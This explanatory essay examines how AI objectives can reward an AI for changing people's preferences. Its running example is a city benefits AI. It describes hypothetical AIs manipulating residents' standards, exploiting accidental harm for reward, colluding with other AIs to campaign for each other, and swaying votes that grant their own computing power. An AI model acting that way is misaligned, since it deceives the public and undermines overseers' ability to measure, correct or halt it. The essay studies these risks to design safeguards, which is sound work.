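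But the agent also benefits from its own accidents. Farquhar and colleagues test a version that takes a random action 10% of the time. It sometimes knocks the person into the river by mistake and then deliberately uses the short path, which raises its average reward to 1.43. They argue that designers often want an agent to adapt in this way. In the city, an AI that had misled residents by accident could offer them less from then on. The objective doesn't reward the agent for pulling the person out of the river, or the city's AI for correcting the letter.

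### Eight ways to judge the AI

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for an AI that can change the people it serves. The objectives differ mainly in which version of the person does the judging. The table applies them to the city, assuming that auditors verify the city's conduct and that the AI can make repairs, provide human review or try to lower residents' standards.

| Objective | Standards that judge the AI | What the city's AI would do |
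|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Those residents hold each quarter | Lower standards if it has long enough to benefit |
| Final | Those residents hold at the end | Lower standards, whatever residents thought at first |
| Initial | Those residents held at the start | Meet the old standards even after residents abandon them |
| Natural shifts | Those residents would have held if it had done nothing | Meet those, whatever residents learn from its work |
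| Constrained real-time | Current ones, which it must leave on their natural course | Do only what changes nobody's standards |
| Myopic | Current ones, one quarter at a time | Whatever pays off within the quarter |
| Privileged | One set that the designers choose | Meet that set |
| Improvement by every standard | Every set residents could come to hold | Act only if none of them rates the result worse than inaction |

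Judging by final standards is the most dangerous objective for the city. In Bob's case it favours conversion even within a single step, because Bob's original objection never counts. Carroll and colleagues note that the usual way of training language models on human ratings resembles this objective, since people rate an answer after reading it, when it may already have influenced them.

The natural shifts objective is counterfactual, with inaction as its baseline. An AI with this objective leaves Bob alone if he starts with his original views, but it still makes Derek a poet, because he would have kept his ambition if the AI had done nothing. The objective also rules out helping people reach better views than they would have reached by themselves. If residents learned from the city's AI how often refusals are wrong and demanded more as a result, their new demand would not count.

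The constrained objective goes further and forbids the AI from changing how people's standards develop. In most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, the AI's best option is then to do nothing. The city would have the same problem, because good service can raise expectations. If repairs led residents to demand more, the constraint would forbid the repairs as well as the campaign.

Myopia removes the reward for slow manipulation, but not for messages that lower people's standards before the next survey. It also leaves the AI with no reason to begin a reform that takes a year.

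The designers could privilege the standards that residents would want if they were well informed and unbiased. This is fine if the designers choose well, but the city turned to acceptance to avoid imposing a contested view of what makes an authority legitimate. Even well-chosen standards do not rule out the poet's problem.

The remaining objective, Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, does not try to avoid influence. It allows any policy that every reachable set of preferences rates at least as highly as inaction. Among those, it selects a policy that the AI cannot make better according to one set of preferences without making it worse according to another. Suppose residents could come to hold either of two sets of standards, which rate the AI's options as follows, with inaction rated 0.

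| Option | Residents who want human review | Residents who want low costs |
|---|---|---|
| Repair errors | 5 | 3 |
| Appoint an official | 8 | −2 |
| Do both | 13 | 1 |

The rule excludes appointing an official alone, because cost-minded residents would prefer inaction. It allows repairs with or without the appointment, and does not rank one of these options above the other, because neither is better by both sets of standards.

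This seems a sensible way to find reforms that few people could object to, but it could block simple improvements if the AI can manipulate opinion. The rule counts every set of preferences that some policy could produce, including sets that only manipulation would produce. If the AI could convince residents that any money spent on claimants is wasted, residents with that belief might rate even simple repairs below inaction. The rule would then forbid the repairs, even if the AI never actually persuaded anyone. The more persuasive the AI is, the more views its actions have to satisfy, and the less the rule may allow it to do. The city could exclude views that only manipulation would produce, but it would first have to decide which those are.

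## Whether these objectives hold up when an AI moves public opinion

Frozen and counterfactual objectives stop the city from rewarding its AI for changing residents' standards. The AI will still affect what people expect of the city, because it writes to everyone who claims a benefit and answers questions from everyone else. Counterfactual objectives also need an estimate of what residents would otherwise have believed, which is harder to make for a whole public than for a single user.

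### Harm without an incentive

Farquhar and colleagues call a variable stable if an agent with no incentive to influence it is unlikely to harm it by accident. They compare such a variable to a puzzle box that comes apart when someone presses the right spots but survives being used as a mallet. A path-specific objective gives the AI no incentive to influence residents' standards, but it protects those standards only if they are also stable.

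Farquhar and colleagues tested their method in Krueger and colleagues' simulated news service, where users grow more interested in whatever the recommender shows them. The simulation had ten types of user and ten types of article, and the researchers ran it with 100 random seeds. They treated users' interests as delicate, but let the recommender build loyalty by giving good service.

All three ways of estimating the baseline slowed the drift in users' interests, with no meaningful loss of accuracy, but none stopped it. Even random recommendations caused some drift, and accurate ones caused more because they showed people the same topics repeatedly. Krueger and colleagues' remedy of moving programs between environments slowed the drift at first but later increased it by making the recommenders more accurate. Something similar could happen in the city if a better benefits office changed residents'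 expectations faster than a bad one.

Farquhar and colleagues think it plausible that political beliefs are harder to change than tastes in news, because most people can think critically and political views already withstand pressure from many sides. A field experiment partly supports this. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned American users of the social network X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 of them completed the study. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, the algorithm raised the share who found the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable by 5.5 percentage points, but it had no detectable effect on which party they supported.

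Belief in a city's right to decide might be as stable as party loyalty or as easily changed as an opinion about a current investigation. The experiment also does not establish whether the algorithm gained anything by changing opinions, so it is not clear evidence about side effects. A city could measure the side effects of its own AI in a pilot. A single bad result would show that residents' standards are unstable, but no number of good results would prove them stable.

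### Credit for the wrong cause

An AI can also keep manipulating people because it has learned the wrong explanation of their behaviour. In *Counterfactual control incentives*, Armstrong and Gorman imagine a mobile game that earns money when players buy expensive weapons. The game's algorithm can match a new player with an expert who carries a costly mace. The player loses, overrates the mace and buys one. To prevent this, the designers make the algorithm predict purchases as if the player's ranking of the weapons had not changed.

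But the player has also learned from the match how to use a mace. This knowledge and the new ranking always appear together in the algorithm's data, so the algorithm can't determine which of them leads to the purchase. If it attributes the purchase to the knowledge, it will predict a purchase even with the old ranking, and it will keep choosing the opponent with the mace.

Suppose the city scores its AI by how many claimants would report a change in income if their standards had stayed the same. The AI sends a letter that explains the reporting deadline and suggests that human review is a luxury. More claimants then report their changes. If the AI attributes the whole increase to the explanation of the deadline, it gets full credit, including for the part that came from lowering claimants' standards.

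The city could separate the two effects by sending some claimants a letter about the deadline only. This works when the designers already suspect which two things the AI has confused. In a comment on the post, the researcher Koen Holtman suggests freezing the player's knowledge as well as the ranking, but adds that each additional frozen variable makes the agent worse at raising purchases. Similarly, an AI that got no credit for anything residents learned from it would have no reason to explain the deadline clearly.

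Tom Everitt, who helped propose the frozen preference model, replied that such influence is a side effect. His group added the word "instrumental" to the name of the incentive to make the distinction clearer. Armstrong answered that the problem was more dangerous than an ordinary side effect, because the agent can learn to act as if it were manipulating people on purpose.

### Effects that no experiment can isolate

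A path-specific objective has to count the direct effect of the AI's service on acceptance but ignore any effect the service has on acceptance by changing residents' standards. Farquhar and colleagues point out that experiments cannot in general identify path-specific effects that extend over more than one step.

An invented example shows why. A city's AI can process claims by an old method or a new one. Under either method, half of the city's neighbourhoods get fast service. Residents who get it come to expect more and start to require human review, which the city does not offer. Residents accept the city only if their service is fast and they do not require review. The city tries each method in randomly chosen neighbourhoods. Both times, half of the neighbourhoods have fast service and nobody accepts the city.

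The objective measures what share of residents would accept the city if they had the new method's service but the standards they would have had under the old method. If both methods are fast in the same neighbourhoods, that share is zero. If the new method is fast exactly where the old one was slow, it is half, because those residents would have fast service and would not yet require review. The trials are consistent with both results, since each neighbourhood is observed under only one method at a time. Trying both methods in turn in the same neighbourhoods would settle the question only if nothing else that affects speed had changed in between.

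Simulations can supply the missing answer if the designers make further assumptions, and in some cases milder assumptions would be enough to put bounds on it. As long as the estimate does not depend on the AI's actions, the AI gains nothing by changing residents' standards. This holds even if the estimate is far from the truth, although the AI would then serve the wrong standards. The city can avoid the calculation by using the standards it recorded in January, if it is willing to ignore every later change.

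### Residents who talk to each other

One way to estimate counterfactual standards is to withhold the AI's letters from some residents and see what they come to require, but the letters can still influence those residents through people they talk to. In the earlier example, 60% of residents require a human official who does not exist, so the score for verified conduct is 40%. Suppose the letters reduce that 60% to 40% among recipients. Friends and relatives pass the argument on, and the share falls to 50% among people who received nothing.

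The score rises from 40% to 50% if the city bases it on the second group's standards. The AI has gained ten points from its letters, although the score counts only people who never read one. The AI now has an incentive to write letters that people will repeat.

Indirect effects can be larger than direct ones. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2025) describes a nationwide experiment in the United States in which Facebook users could share that they had voted and see how many others had. The direct effect was 60,000 additional votes, and contagion among friends added another 280,000.

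Most experiments assume that one person's treatment does not affect another person's outcome. *Identifying Treatment and Spillover Effects with Control-Based and Forecast-Based Counterfactuals* (2026) explains that when this assumption fails, the difference between the treatment and control groups mixes direct effects with spillovers, even if researchers assigned people at random. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) holds that a control group can never be isolated from a recommender's indirect effects.

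The AI can itself carry influence from one group to the other. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a video platform whose recommender learns from all its users together, so a change in what some people watch can change what it recommends to the rest. The city's AI might likewise learn from its letters which arguments work, then use them in its answers on the city's website.

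Spillovers usually make an effect look smaller than it is. In the earlier trial of letters, acceptance was 70% among residents who got them and 62% among the rest, an apparent gain of 8 points. If acceptance would have been 55% without any letters, the letters raised it by 15 points in the first group and 7 in the second.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues recommend assigning whole networks or communities to one condition or the other, as technology companies do when they test new features. A national ministry could give the AI to 100 towns and withhold it from another 100. This is probably the best available method, but it is expensive, and it leaves the ministry with 200 towns to compare instead of millions of people. A city with ten districts could compare only those ten. National newspapers would still reach every town, and the comparison would be much less useful once the other towns got AI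 systems.

### A baseline in a world full of AI

It may soon be hard to find a town whose opinions no AI has influenced. *Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee et al., 2026) argues that when journalists, politicians and citizens all rely on a few similar models, public agreement can come to reflect the models' defaults more than shared evidence. This could happen even if every model did what its developers and users wanted. People talk to these models in private, so nobody can publicly contest a bias as they would a false newspaper report. Deliberate influence would add to the problem. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025) warns that groups of AI agents could run thousands of experiments an hour to find out which messages work, and could erode the legitimacy of institutions.

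A designer who uses counterfactual beliefs must therefore decide which AI systems to leave out of the counterfactual world. Leaving out only the city's own AI seems simplest, but it doesn't remove the influence of other AIs. Suppose the national ministry also has an AI, and either AI's campaign would be enough to lower residents' standards. In the counterfactual world without the city's letters, the ministry's letters would still have lowered those standards. The city's AI gains nothing from its own campaign but benefits from the ministry's, and the ministry's AI benefits from the city's. If the two could cooperate, each would have a reason to campaign on the other's behalf.

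A baseline that leaves out all AI has a different problem. Residents require a human official who can overturn refusals because an AI issues those refusals. In a world without AI, they would never have needed to form a view about this, so the baseline provides no answer to one of the most important questions.

The city can't restore the old beliefs by switching its AI off either. In Gauthier and colleagues' experiment, the opinions of people who left X's algorithmic feed did not shift comparably in the other direction. People who had followed conservative activists because of the algorithm kept seeing their posts after leaving it. Users had chosen their original feeds, so differences between the two groups may explain part of the asymmetry. Bak-Coleman and colleagues make the same point about the language-learning app Duolingo. If someone stops using it for a week and still speaks the language,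 that doesn't show that the app taught them nothing.

The most practical response is for the city to choose a baseline it can defend in public, rather than look for beliefs that no AI has influenced. The baseline could assume that the city's own AI sends plain notices and that everything else stays the same. This would still prevent the AI from increasing its reward through its own letters, unless it could cooperate with other systems. The city would need other rules for those systems, and residents could reasonably disagree with its choice of baseline.

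### Planning around beliefs that residents do not hold

An AI scored by counterfactual acceptance still has to run a benefits office for claimants whose actual acceptance may be different. In the earlier example, 90% of claimants who accept the city's right to decide report changes in their income, compared with 60% of the others. Suppose a scandal reduces acceptance to 40%, but the AI plans for the baseline level of 70%. It expects 81% of claimants to report their changes, but only 72% do. For every 1,000 claimants whose income changes, it has prepared to find 190 unreported changes, but there are 280.

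Holtman describes agents of this kind as planning in one world and acting in another. A wrong prediction loses a recommender some clicks, but it can leave an authority with too few staff, unpaid taxes or a rule that nobody follows.

The designer could let the AI predict compliance from real acceptance and use counterfactual acceptance only to judge the results. But if better compliance raises the score, the AI again gains from changing what residents believe.

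A better compromise is to have the AI plan from the latest survey and assume that acceptance will stay at that level until the next one. If acceptance falls from 70% to 60% during the quarter, the AI overestimates reporting by only 3 points, and it corrects the error when the new figures arrive. While planning, it gets no credit for changing acceptance. But it would still benefit from any accidental change once the next survey recorded it, as Farquhar and colleagues' agent did after knocking someone into the river by mistake.

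### When two points decide who is in charge

A side effect that would barely change a score can decide which authority the AI obeys. Suppose 51% of residents prefer the national ministry and 49% prefer the council, so the AI applies the ministry's rules. It would score the same under either body, so it has no incentive to favour one. But the council's rules are simpler, which makes the AI's answers about them clearer, and over a year this leads 2% of residents to switch to the council. The council now has 51% support, so the AI applies its rules to every claim in the city.

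A survey might not detect the change. If the city surveys 1,000 randomly chosen residents, it has about a 26% chance of finding the council ahead when true support is 49%, and about a 74% chance when it is 51%. To detect a 2-point effect reliably in an experiment, the city would need nearly 10,000 residents in each group, before allowing for spillovers.

Using counterfactual beliefs doesn't remove this sensitivity. If the AI must obey the body that residents would have preferred under the baseline, and their support is split nearly 50-50, it has to estimate that split to within a percentage point. Small errors in the baseline would then determine which body is in charge, and residents would find those errors harder to check than a count of survey answers.

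The city could require a clear margin, so that authority changes hands only when the challenger has at least 55% support. A 2-point side effect would then usually not change who holds authority, but it would if the challenger already had 54%. The AI might also go on obeying a body that 54% of residents want to replace.

### Public support as a source of computing power

*Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, August 2026) proposes a governance model that uses margins of this kind and has the same problem of manipulation. Under the model, the people an AI agent affects decide whether it gets computing power. In each period, verified individuals spend a special currency either to authorise the agent or to halt it. The agent has none of this currency. If the vote succeeds, the agent receives a signed licence for a limited amount of computation, and the hardware stops when the licence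 runs out. An independently certified safety limit caps the amount, however popular the agent is.

The model gives more weight to broad support than to wealthy support. If supporters contribute c₁, c₂ and so on, their combined support is

S = (√c₁ + √c₂ + …)².

In Chandra and colleagues' example, five supporters contribute 4 units each and one objector contributes 36. The objector contributes more than all the supporters together, but support comes to (5 × √4)² = 100 and the objection to only 36, which leaves the agent with a net support of 64. To start, the agent needs enough support in absolute terms and a net support above a set margin. It may be allowed to continue with a lower margin, so that small fluctuations don't keep switching it on and off.

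Chandra and colleagues identify manipulation of these voters by the agent as the central open problem. An agent can persuade people, create the appearance of popular support, or behave well mainly to build a reputation, and then receive computing power from the vote it has shaped. They state what a solution would have to achieve. Let θ list what the agent is really worth to each person, and let θ̃ list what it seems worth to them after manipulation. The mechanism is δ-robust if it makes the same decision for θ̃ as for θ whenever

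‖θ̃ − θ‖ ≤ δ,

which means that no manipulation up to size δ can change the outcome. They do not prove that their mechanism has this property for any useful δ.

A small change to the paper's example shows how mild persuasion can change the result. Suppose the agent needs net support of 70 to start but has only 64, and people contribute exactly what the agent is worth to them. If the agent persuades a sixth, indifferent person that it is worth 0.09 units, support rises to (10 + 0.3)² = 106.09, net support rises to 70.09, and the agent gets its licence. The formula that protects the vote against one rich objector also makes it easy to sway by mildly persuading many people, and an AI that writes thousands of letters is well suited to doing that.

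Any threshold has this weakness when opinion is close to it. The condition can therefore hold only when public support is further from the threshold than the agent could move it. To check this, an overseer would need to know θ, which is again what people would have thought without the agent's influence.

Chandra and colleagues offer three partial remedies. Liability would depend on what the agent did, regardless of public opinion. The company that deploys the agent would post a bond and lose it if an investigation found harm. Anyone could challenge the finding and appeal. These remedies make popularity less useful as a defence, but they apply only after the vote. They also require a trusted investigator, because hardware can verify which model ran and how much computation it used, but not whether it hurt anyone. Only people who paid to halt the agent could receive compensation, so a resident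 the agent had persuaded not to object would get nothing.

They would also separate operating the agent from governing it. In the city, the AI that decides claims would have no part in the survey or in any vote on its own future. This removes its most direct ways of influencing the results, though its ordinary letters would still reach the voters.

Finally, a vote to halt would lead to a pause and a review with due process instead of an immediate shutdown. This gives people time to discover manipulation, including by the agent's opponents, who might otherwise get it shut down with a single well-timed scandal. But a pause can't undo what has already happened. Chandra and colleagues rate public services such as benefits as only a medium fit for their model, partly because their effects are not fully reversible. Someone wrongly refused benefits can lose their home before a review begins.

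### Independent measurement

Besides relying on the AI's objective, the city could have an independent office choose whom to survey, word the questions and keep the answers anonymous. This would prevent the AI from selecting friendly respondents and give residents less reason to fear that an answer could affect their benefits, but it would not stop the AI from persuading residents.

Open consultations are easier to corrupt than random surveys. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) reports that AI-generated comments are already flooding American agencies' rulemaking, and warns that agencies may soon be unable to tell real public input from manufactured input. It favours having agency staff who can evaluate vendors' systems, along with rights to audit those systems. It also warns that agencies could manipulate the public with AI tools meant to explain their decisions. An auditor who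 answers to the council would be poorly placed to stop this, since the council benefits from acceptance.

### Keeping the score out of training

The city could measure acceptance without using it to train the AI. The AI would learn from verified decisions, and the council would use the survey to find out where residents were dissatisfied. This removes the AI's most direct incentive to manipulate public opinion, and the council loses little because it still gets the survey results.

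It works only if the city also doesn't use the score to choose between AI systems. Suppose the city tries eight versions that decide claims equally well, but some happen to write more persuasive letters, which makes acceptance vary with a standard deviation of 2 points. If these differences follow a normal distribution, the version with the highest acceptance will score about 2.8 points above the mean, on average, because of its letters. Renewing a contract with whichever company's AI has the highest acceptance would likewise favour persuasive letters.

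Officials will be tempted to use the score anyway, since it measures something they care about. An independent office could reduce the temptation by publishing the survey results only after the city has chosen its system using other criteria.

### Appeals, audits and elections

Appeals test the city's conduct directly, because a reviewer overturns a refusal on the facts of the claim, whatever most residents think of the city. But claimants need to understand a decision before they can challenge it, and *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cautions that AI can make public decisions harder to understand and question. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues add that appeals take almost no effort to write with AI, so a few people could submit more than officials can read. If officials use another AI to sort the appeals, that system helps decide who gets a hearing.

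The number of successful appeals is also a poor measure of error, because it depends on what people believe. In the earlier example, the AI makes 120 errors a year in 1,000 claims from disabled applicants. If one in ten of these errors leads to a successful appeal, the city learns of 12. If soothing letters halve the number of appeals, the city learns of only 6, and the service seems to have improved. A random check of 250 of these claims would find about 30 errors in either case. The city therefore needs random checks as well as appeals.

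Elections could replace surveys in deciding whom the AI obeys. The AI would follow whichever body the law puts in charge, and residents could change that body or its powers by voting. A few voters whom the AI has influenced can also decide an election. But an election takes place on a known date, after opponents have had a chance to answer, and a secret ballot lets people oppose the council without fear. Residents who vote are also making a decision, whereas with a survey the AI would take instructions from opinions they may hardly have considered.

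The AI could still have a stake in the election result. If it scores higher under the council's rules than under the ministry's, it gains when voters elect politicians who favour the council, just as it gained when a survey favoured the council. The city would have to judge the AI in a way that did not depend on who won, and keep it from discussing the election with residents beyond practical questions such as where to vote. An elected government is also not entitled to do whatever it likes with an AI, as the South African ruling on automated grants illustrates.
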